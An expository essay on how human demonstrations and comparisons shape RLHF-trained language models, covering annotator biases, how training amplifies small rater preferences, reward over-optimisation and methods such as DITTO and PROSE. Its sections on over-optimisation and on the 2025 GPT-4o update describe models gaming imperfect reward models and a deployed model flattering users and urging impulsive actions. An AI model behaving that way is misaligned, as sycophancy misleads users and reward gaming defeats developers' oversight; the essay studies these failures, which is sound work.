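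Even a β that varies cannot describe a bias that always pushes in the same direction. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several such biases. Estimating β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to notice only the most intense moments. When the simulated people had both biases, assuming β = 1 led to a loss of 0.37, on a scale where 0 means acting perfectly on the person's values and 1 means doing no better than chance. Estimating β reduced the loss to 0.11, and modeling the biases correctly reduced it to 0.05. Estimating β did not help with excessive optimism or pessimism, partly because the β that fitted one set of values did not fit another.

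Length bias can cause larger errors than these averages suggest. Suppose the person values B most but adds two units to A for its length when judging. With β = 2, they will pick A 88 per cent of the time, as often as an unbiased person who values A most. If they pick A in nine out of ten comparisons, a developer who ignores the bias would calculate odds of nearly nine million to one that they value A most.

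Demonstrations could reveal the mistake. With β = 0.5 for writing, someone who values A most would write A 55 per cent of the time and B 33 per cent, and someone who values B most would do the reverse. A few dozen demonstrations would usually be enough to tell which reply the person values most. This works only if the person can write both replies and their writing isn't biased in some other way, such as by keeping answers short to save time.

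### Beliefs about what the model can do

People's judgements of a machine's behaviour may also depend on what they think it can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car drives well and −10 if it falls, and the long road is worth 5. Someone who thinks the car has a 90 per cent chance of managing the cliff values the short road at 8 and prefers it, while someone who puts the chance at 40 per cent values it at −2 and prefers the long road. They want the same things, but under a standard reward model their different preferences would imply that one of them cares more about safety.

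Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose valuing each option as if the machine will then behave as the annotator expects. To test whether expectations matter, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one drive was faster and the other more cautious, but both were legal. After attention checks, the researchers analysed answers from 46 people per group, using only those in which participants were extremely confident.

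People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving slightly more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The crash may have lowered people's estimate of the car's ability, or it may only have made danger more vivid. Participants' written comments on the car were more negative after the crash, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

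Beliefs of this kind could partly explain why the students in Basu and colleagues' study wanted to be driven more defensively than they drove themselves. A passenger who trusts their own reflexes more than a computer's would have good reason to want extra caution, even if they value speed and safety exactly as they do when driving. Similarly, an annotator who thinks a language model often invents references might mark down an answer for including them, even when the references are real.

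In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, an annotator's mistaken belief about the agent's abilities usually made the trained agent worse. An agent that could move perfectly averaged 7.92 points when the simulated annotator knew this, and 3.47 when the annotator thought half its moves would be random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.36 with an annotator who knew this, and −8.45 with one who expected perfection. At a low level of randomness, however, assuming perfection worked better than an accurate belief. The researchers suggest telling annotators about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does.

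### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Each correction so far has required an assumption about people's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data on behaviour would make such assumptions unnecessary. They describe a person as a combination of values and a planner, the process that turns values into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour. For any set of values, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, so even a perfect record of what the person would do in every situation rules out no set of values.

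Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to an annotator who writes short answers and prefers long ones, they would be:

- The annotator values nothing, and simply behaves this way.
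- The annotator is perfectly rational, and values writing short answers and choosing long ones for their own sake.
- The annotator values the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of these absurd explanations adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. A believable explanation has to add a great deal, such as how strongly the annotator favours length and how this varies with topic and tiredness. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the believable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which they argue for but don't prove. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

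Every believable explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. For example, the formulas for noisy choice use β and r only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. A person with β = 2 who values A above B behaves exactly like a person with β = −2 who values B above A by the same amount and usually picks what they like less. Researchers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive. This assumption is sensible, but the person's choices could not confirm it.

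Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, because they express a view about what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly make these assumptions about each other and often agree on them, so inferring someone's values seems easier in daily life than the theorem suggests. But people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions they are asked.

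Looking at how a person reaches a decision could help in inferring what they value. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing as though he has that pair. Alice stays in the game. She would do this if she wanted to win money and was relying on the odds, or if she wanted to flatter Bob by losing and was relying on his confident manner. Someone who knew whether she had been thinking about the cards or about Bob could tell which she wanted, but only by assuming they had understood her thoughts correctly.

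### What calibration tasks add

Calibration tasks supply some of the missing information by giving people known values to act on, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their coloured squares. Developers could try this with text by asking annotators to write and judge answers under a scoring rule, such as one point for each correct fact and none for length. Suppose the rule makes reply A worth 2 and reply B worth 3, and judges have a β of 2. Unbiased judges would pick A in about 12 of 100 comparisons, while judges who add one unit to A for its length would pick it in about 50. The same annotators' written answers would show how often they fall short of the rule when writing.

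The developer could then correct for these errors when the annotators go back to using their own judgment. This assumes that people really adopt the assigned values. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in some settings, and in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' vehicle game, people who had learned the same scoring still applied it in different ways. It also assumes that people make the same errors with their own values as with assigned ones. An annotator might follow a clear rule carefully during a test, then judge by length when asked only which answer is better.

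Even with perfect calibration, the developer would still have to decide whether an annotator's preference is a careless habit to correct or part of what the annotator values. For example, an annotator might ignore length whenever the rule says to, but pick longer answers when free to choose. That annotator can judge without favouring length, but may still value longer answers.

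## What models become when trained on each kind of data

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. They rarely try to infer a single set of values from both before training, so any gap between the two kinds of data passes into the model.

### What imitation copies

A model that imitates annotators copies their mistakes and habits along with their good answers. Stiennon and colleagues add that the training loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

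Imitation can also teach a model to assert things it does not know. Suppose annotators answer questions about when certain bridges opened, and always look up the year and state it plainly. A model that can only narrow each date down to ten equally likely years gets the lowest loss by giving each year a tenth of the probability and "I'm not sure" none, because no annotator wrote that. The model will then state a year as confidently as the annotators who looked it up, but it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

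Comparisons may also reward confident guesses, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Comparisons could correct this if judges checked the dates and preferred "I'm not sure" to a wrong year.

### How training enlarges a small preference

RLHF adjusts the model to raise the average of r(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]. Adding a little probability to answer y changes this average at the rate

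r(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] − λ

If the rate were higher for one answer than for the others, the model could do better by moving probability towards that answer. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for every answer, which gives

π(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, trace this result to work by Brian Ziebart in 2010. For any two answers, it implies

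π(A) / π(B) = [π_SFT(A) / π_SFT(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

In the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that raters prefer A to B. Training therefore multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and λ is 1, it will give A exactly as often as raters choose it. With a smaller λ, it will give the favoured answer more often than raters choose it.

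Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time. This gives odds of 1.10 to 1, or a reward difference of 0.096. With λ at 0.05, training raises the odds to the 20th power, or about 6.8 to 1. Two variants that were equally likely before training end up at about 87 and 13 per cent. The table compares this with the 62 per cent preference for longer answers in AlpacaFarm.

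| λ | Final share if raters choose A 52.4% of the time | Final share if raters choose A 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Penalties this small are common in research. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used values of λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for four small models, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used 0.005. These values are only roughly comparable, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, which researchers often change. For example, if annotators have a low rationality coefficient, all the reward differences shrink, but a developer who tunes λ for the best results may choose a smaller value and cancel the effect.

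This idealised calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, although developers usually stop earlier, and that the two variants are otherwise equally good and start out equally likely. If the model originally used a phrase in 1 per cent of cases, its use would rise only to about 6 per cent. Juzek and Ward's abstracts differed in several words, so the 0.096 reflects their combined effect, and each word would have a smaller effect.

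The reward model must also learn the preference accurately. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people.

Training also magnifies uncertainty in the original measurement. The plausible range for the preference Juzek and Ward measured was roughly 49 to 56 per cent, which at λ = 0.05 corresponds to a final share of 31 to 99 per cent. Their experiment therefore can't show that raters' tastes caused the overuse of these words, but it shows that the cause could be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

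A preference rate of 52.4 per cent could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 52.4 per cent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. RLHF produces the same model in both cases. In the second case, the people who prefer B, nearly half of the total, would receive A 87 per cent of the time.

### Style and variety in tuned models

The same formula predicts that texts will become more alike. Suppose a model makes ten independent choices of style in each text, each between two equally likely options, and raters slightly favour one option every time. Before training, each combination of choices appears in one text in 1,024. If training raises the probability of each favoured option to 87 per cent, about a quarter of texts will have the same combination.

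Researchers have found such differences between human writing and that of tuned models, which developers have trained to follow instructions. In the best-known study, as *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises it, Reinhart and colleagues gave several models 500 words of human text, asked for the next 500, and measured 66 features of grammar and style. The tuned models used present participial clauses ("closing the door, she sighed") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Base versions of the Llama models imitated human text better than the tuned versions did.

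*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar result with English texts of many genres. A base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest to human style overall. One tuned model failed badly on some texts, all of which scored nearly the same on two dimensions of style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), from the same research group, adds that departures from human style differ by model and genre, so there is no single "AI language".

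Vocabulary and grammar do not always change together. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that RLHF changed the variety of models' vocabulary and made their texts more homogeneous, while another study found that people's texts had more varied grammar than models' but less varied vocabulary. Tuning can also suppress a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a base Llama model used 28 formatting features, such as headings and bullet points, in ten essays. The tuned version used 5, and it used no em dashes, though the base model had used only four.

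These studies don't show how much of the change comes from comparisons. Tuned models have usually also learned from demonstrations, many of them written by other models. The tests also require models to continue a text, which is what base models learn to do. To separate the causes, researchers would have to measure style after each stage of training. Yang and colleagues did this for agreement with users and found that most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning.

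### When people stop liking the result

If a reward model correctly describes raters' preferences, raters will still slightly prefer the favoured style in such comparisons however often the trained model uses it, so asking them will not reveal a problem. Over-optimisation, by contrast, shows up in people's judgments.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisation models against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, annotators liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with annotators' preferences.

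Over-optimisation also occurs when the target is resemblance to a demonstration. When the researchers optimised for ROUGE, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording reappears in the model's, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

Such tests need many human judgments, so researchers now usually replace the people with a large "gold" reward model and train a smaller reward model on its judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this method in 2023, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Their main finding, as summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold model's scores.

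*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with two alternatives. For each of 1,000 prompts, each model picked the best of up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own picks higher than the alternatives scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's picks lowest.

Choosing the best of n answers moves a model away from its starting point by a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5 when n is 405. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, and one of Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised models reached 250. Tests with a gold model can also miss a bias it shares with the smaller model. If both score longer answers higher, training can make answers much longer without lowering the gold score.

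### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

A change in rewards can alter a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

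The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 below an equally likely honest one. With λ at 0.05, the model will flatter 12 per cent of the time. If users' ratings then add 0.15 to the flattering reply's score, it scores 0.05 higher than the honest one, and the model flatters 73 per cent of the time.

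Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, the public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. Users' ratings thus favoured behaviour that OpenAI's stated principle discouraged, and OpenAI followed the ratings.

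The ratings also came too early to show how people would find the model over longer use. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company published no figures and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so the case is better evidence that such ratings can shift a model than of how much they shifted this one. It also doesn't show how agreeable replies written by the users themselves would have been.

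### Why a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from comparisons, and it can lose some of this information but cannot add to it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why training through a reward model often works better than training the language model directly on the same comparisons, as DPO does. They prove that both methods produce the same model under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language models.

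The researchers trained small models to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For another, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new training pair. Both versions used DPO, but the one with the reward model won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries.

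Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the benefit. Almost tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from having more examples. The benefit also persisted when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so it did not depend on the reward model having been trained on more varied texts.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from less data. They compare this to a maze, where a model can recognise a good route once it learns to check that the route reaches the exit without passing through walls, but to produce one it has to learn which way to turn at every point. Reinforcement learning then searches for a model whose summaries do well by the simpler standard, which rules out a great many other models.

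If this explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. It also brought no improvement when the researchers replaced preferences with a ROUGE score. A judge can work out that score only by knowing the human-written summary for each post, in which case it could simply write that summary.

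Swamy and colleagues used one kind of task and mostly a language model as the judge, and they say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If it is right, better results after RLHF do not mean that the training discovered anything new about what people want. A simple rule such as "longer is better" is easier to learn than a subtle standard of quality, so the process that makes reward models efficient might also favour crude shortcuts, although the experiments did not test this.

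Reinforcement learning adds much less when a model has already learned the task from demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a small model to diagnose faults in computer systems that train AI. A program scored each answer, with partial credit. On held-out test tasks, training on 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score from 34.0 to 85.5 per cent. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after that added 0.33 points (plausible range 0.02 to 0.68). The same reinforcement learning without demonstrations added 3.0 points.

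The researchers suggest that the remaining mistakes were too consistent for reinforcement learning to correct. Their algorithm compares the scores of several answers to the same question and learns from the differences. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often made the same mistake in every answer, which left no differences to learn from.

This result suggests that demonstrations can provide most of the benefit of training when their quality is high and the task has a definite answer. Neither condition holds for most of the writing that annotators do. The result does not show that people's demonstrations are more useful than their comparisons, because the demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks, and no human judgment entered the reward. Longer training or a larger model could also change the result.

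### Training on both signals at once

The exp(r/λ) formula also shows that when annotators write one kind of answer but prefer another, ordinary RLHF mostly follows their preferences at the penalties researchers commonly use. Suppose annotators write a short answer 80 per cent of the time but prefer a long one in 70 per cent of comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds of a short answer are 4 to 1. With the penalty λ at 1, RLHF multiplies those odds by 3/7, and the model still writes short answers 63 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.05, it multiplies them by (3/7)^20, and short answers all but disappear.

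Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead train the reward model on demonstrations and preferences together. It learns to score demonstrations above the language model's current answers, and preferred answers above rejected ones. For a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, they show that the result is an average of what the two datasets imply, weighted by their sizes.

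The larger dataset therefore has more influence on the model. With about as much data as InstructGPT had (12,725 demonstrations and at least 200,000 pairs), the model in the example would write short answers 33 per cent of the time. If the two numbers were swapped, it would do so 77 per cent of the time. A developer can change the weights, but can't tell from a dataset's size how well it reflects what people want.

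In Li and colleagues' experiments, joint training scored higher than ordinary RLHF across several model sizes and data mixtures. They scored the small models with a separate reward model and the larger ones with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the small-model experiments, though, the "demonstrations" were model-written replies that annotators had preferred. Both signals came from judging, so those experiments could not show what happens when people write one thing and reward another.

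### Ranking a person's own writing first

Shaikh and colleagues resolve the conflict by assuming that people prefer their own writing to a model's. Their method, DITTO, first trains a model to imitate fewer than ten texts by one person. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO ranks the person's text above all of them. It repeats this several times, also ranking answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. DITTO never collects the person's preferences, so their text ranks higher even where they would have preferred the model's answer.

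DITTO assumes that writers prefer their own text to the model's. For the political paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study, writers usually preferred the AI's text, so DITTO would often have trained the model to avoid the paragraphs they liked better.

However, it did well in a small test with emails. Sixteen people each supplied four demonstrations, then compared emails from five systems without knowing which system had written each one.

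| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no personal information | 27.3% |

This is one of the few tests in which the same people wrote the demonstrations and judged the systems trained on them. Participants clearly preferred emails closer to their own demonstrations over GPT-4's usual style, which is evidence against a general preference for polished AI prose. But they could start their demonstrations from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed nearly half of it, so the demonstrations already reflected some judgments about AI text. They also never compared the systems' emails with their own.

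It is unclear why DITTO did better than plain imitation. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the added comparisons supply more training data. But Swamy and colleagues prove that, in one version of a closely related method, comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers changes the model in exactly the same way, on average, as supervised fine-tuning. The proof does not apply directly to DITTO, which uses a different loss, but it does show that extra pairs are not enough to explain the improvement.

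Shaikh and colleagues also tested DITTO against training on ordinary comparisons, using one author's data. Four demonstrations with DITTO brought the model close to the author's style, but 500 of the author's judgments of the original model's answers did not. None of those answers resembled what the author would have written, so choosing between them conveyed little about the author's style. Comparisons were more useful when the model had first learned from the demonstrations, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. One person's results may not generalise, and the author knew what the experiment was testing.

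### Turning writing samples into stated preferences

Another approach is to infer a person's preferences from their writing and describe them in words. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PROSE. A language model attempts the same task as the user, compares its text with theirs, and writes a description of what the user seems to want. It then tries the task again using that description and revises the description, for up to five rounds. Finally, it checks each part of the description against the user's other texts and removes any part they do not support.

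PROSE again follows the user's demonstrations, since the user makes no comparisons. It cannot distinguish a preference from a habit, so if someone writes short emails because they are busy, its description of their preferences will probably include short emails. An advantage over DITTO is that the user can read and correct this description.

In the main tests, GPT-4o played the users and followed preferences that the researchers had assigned. On a scale from 0 (the model knows nothing about the user) to 100 (the model has the full list of preferences), PROSE scored about 73, compared with 40 for an earlier method. Showing the model the user's past texts scored 84, and combining the texts with PROSE scored 88. Sixteen people later compared some of the outputs and chose the combination over the texts alone 69.4 per cent of the time.

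The tests use simulated users, whose writing always matches their assigned preferences. The results show that a model can recover preferences from writing that expresses them faithfully, but they don't measure how often people's writing does this.

The earlier method learned from users' edits to the model's drafts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead had the user and the model write separately, partly because editing a draft influences what the user writes. Baumler and colleagues found the same influence in their study, where edited texts stayed closer to the model's style than to the participants' own style.

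### Learning from experts' edits

An edit combines writing and judging, since the editor rejects a piece of text and writes its replacement. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) therefore treats edits as a good source of comparisons. The researchers took 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and trained reward models to score each edited version above the draft. The training data always ranks the edited version higher, as DITTO does with the person's text, but the edited version is a revision of a particular draft and keeps whatever the editor saw no need to change.

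The test of the reward models used 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. The best model matched 74 per cent of the judgments, averaged across the datasets. Some of that success may come from recognising AI prose. On one dataset that paired human with AI texts, the model was almost always right, but so was a commercial AI detector. When people had written both texts, the model was right 67 per cent of the time and the detector 47 per cent, so the reward model had also learned something about quality.

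The researchers then had a language model edit 100 drafts in 20 ways and used the reward model to pick the best version of each. Nine professional writers ranked these picks above both a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. They agreed with the reward model's ordering 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when its scores differed by more than a point.

The same reward model, trained on experts' edits, predicted experts' judgments fairly well, but on votes from Chatbot Arena it agreed with people only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. These votes are hard to predict in any case, and the best system that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested reached only about 60 per cent. The votes also compare answers that are longer and more varied than the edited paragraphs. Even so, a developer who used this reward model would favour expert writers' judgments over the voters'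 wherever the two groups disagree.

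## When each signal is closer to what people intend

If an annotator writes a short answer but prefers a long one, a developer needs a standard independent of both the writing and the judging to tell which is closer to what the person intends. Asking the annotator to write or judge again only adds another demonstration or comparison.

*Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s, economists agreed on a standard, assuming that people's preferences were complete, consistent and independent of context, and that choices revealed them. Experiments like those with bets and dictionaries then undermined this standard, and economists still disagree about what should replace it.

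Suppose someone asks how to regain enthusiasm for their career and receives a short answer and a long one. One possible standard is which answer they would choose after trying the advice in each. Another is reflective endorsement, meaning which answer they would approve of after thinking calmly about what they want from an assistant. A developer could also measure benefit, for example by comparing how people who received each kind of answer feel about their work six months later.

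Later choices have an advantage over earlier ones because people learn. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it the next month. The newcomers did not want to pay the fees, but had not yet learned to avoid them. But experience can also change what people want. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat. Someone who prefers long answers after a year of reading them may have discovered that they are useful, or may just have got used to them.

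Reflective endorsement relies on what people say, which may not match what they do. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists should not take such reports at face value, but should not ignore them either, because it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering their opinion.

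Measured benefit depends least on what people say or choose, but someone has to decide what to measure. Bernheim, an economist who prefers to define welfare by choice, argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

None of these standards is entirely neutral. A later choice is a comparison made with more information, so it may favour comparisons. Reflective endorsement resembles a stated principle, so it may favour stated principles. A signal can therefore look better in a test partly because it is the same kind of act as the standard.

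### Which choices to discount

Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not serve a person's true interests: the person chose passively, the options were complex, the person had little experience with them, someone was marketing them, or the benefits and drawbacks came at different times.

People can accept a default passively even when the stakes are high. At four companies, 25 to 43 per cent of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 per cent if the company enrolled them automatically. An annotator writing from scratch has no default to accept, but one editing a model's draft does, so a sentence they leave unchanged may reflect either approval or inertia.

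Marketing mainly distorts comparisons. Investors pay very different fees for funds that track the same share index, partly because some funds have better marketing. A model trained to win approval also produces text designed to appeal, so raters who judge its answers are in a similar position to those investors. Inexperience affects both comparisons and written answers, because annotators rarely have to use the answers they write or prefer, and so rarely learn which ones work.

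The effect of timing is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a student can get either hints or a full solution from an AI tutor. Compared with the solution, working from hints costs 4 units of effort now and brings 6 units of benefit next week. The student gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. When they plan ahead, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so hints are worth

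½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1

and they ask for hints. When the problem is in front of them, the effort counts in full, so hints are worth

½ × 6 − 4 = −1

and they prefer the solution. Beshears and colleagues use the same figures for an investment, and point out that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences. Annotators who write face a similar cost, because the effort comes now and the benefit to a reader comes later, if at all.

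Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for using conflicting choices. Option x is unambiguously better than option y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is available. An annotator might write a short answer when they could have written a long one, then pick a long answer over a short one. Neither length is then unambiguously better for that annotator, so the rule can't rank them unless someone finds a reason to discount one of the choices.

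Asking people which of their choices to trust does not provide such a reason, because their answer is another choice, made in its own circumstances. If the student decides in advance whether the planned or the immediate choice should count, they decide from the planner's point of view.

Bernheim and Rangel's most persuasive reason for discounting a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only left for traffic, not because they want to be hit. A choice counts as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and chose differently once they understood them. A simple test of knowledge may be enough to identify such cases.

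This rule favours neither judging nor writing in general. It would discount a rater's preference for an answer whose errors they missed, and a short demonstration by someone who did not know what a fuller answer could contain. Developers could point out the error or the missing content and see whether the annotator changes their mind.

The two economists also consider trusting simple choices over complicated ones, which would favour a comparison between two short answers. But choices between pairs can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Another possibility is to follow whatever a person chooses most often. Most people read far more than they write, so this could favour judgments simply because there are more of them. People may also choose best in situations that are rare.

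Their distinction between conditions that belong to the experience of an option and those that belong to the act of choosing it also helps to separate writing from reading. A car's colour is the same whoever chooses it, so someone choosing a car for another person should respect that person's taste in colour. The effort of writing, by contrast, disappears when a model does the writing. By this test, a developer should ignore brevity that comes only from saving effort, but should respect a passenger's wish for a gentler ride than they would give themselves when driving, because they will still be a passenger.

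### Testing instructions against past choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested AI agents against choices people made later. They asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the task. They then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. Each person received a bonus from one lottery, which either they or an agent had chosen, so they had reason to choose and write carefully.

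The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the later choices of the 267 people in the analysis.

| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Just two earlier choices from the less obvious problems were enough to match the written instructions. All 13 choices did 3 percentage points better than the instructions, a statistically significant lead but less than half a decision per person. Claude's own instructions did about as well as the choices and were more than six times as long as the participants'. These preferences could therefore be put into words, but many participants did not manage it.

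Participants were also poor at telling which signal worked better for them. Choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. Participants also picked one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom the pick made a difference, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Using people's later choices as the standard may have favoured past choices. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so someone who misjudged a certain kind of gamble would probably misjudge it again. An agent that had seen the first mistake could predict the second and get credit for it. An agent with a perfect description of the person's goals would avoid the mistake, and the researchers would count that as an error. If this happened in only 3 of every 100 decisions, it would account for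 the whole difference.

The detailed results don't settle whether the choices or the instructions are closer to what people intend. On easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, the choices predicted 99 per cent of decisions and the instructions 95 per cent. People presumably made few mistakes on these problems, so some of the instructions must have been misleading or incomplete. But the choices had the largest advantage among people who often broke the standard rules of consistency, for example by changing their preference when the researchers scaled down every chance of winning by the same factor. Among people who never did this, there was no significant difference. Ellis and Huang suggest that the less consistent people have more complex preferences that are harder to describe. These people may also repeat more mistakes, and their later choices cannot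 show which explanation is right.

The experiment compares choices with instructions, and nobody in it produced an example of good work, so it gives no reason to trust comparisons over demonstrations. It does give developers a reason not to rely only on what annotators say they want, especially since a taste in prose is probably harder to describe than a taste for risk.

### Clicks, ideals and values

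Companies that recommend articles and posts also have to decide which signal to follow. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers trained models to predict both answers, then used one of the predictions, or random choice, to recommend an article to each of 6,488 new people. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

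The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had declined it. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
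| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

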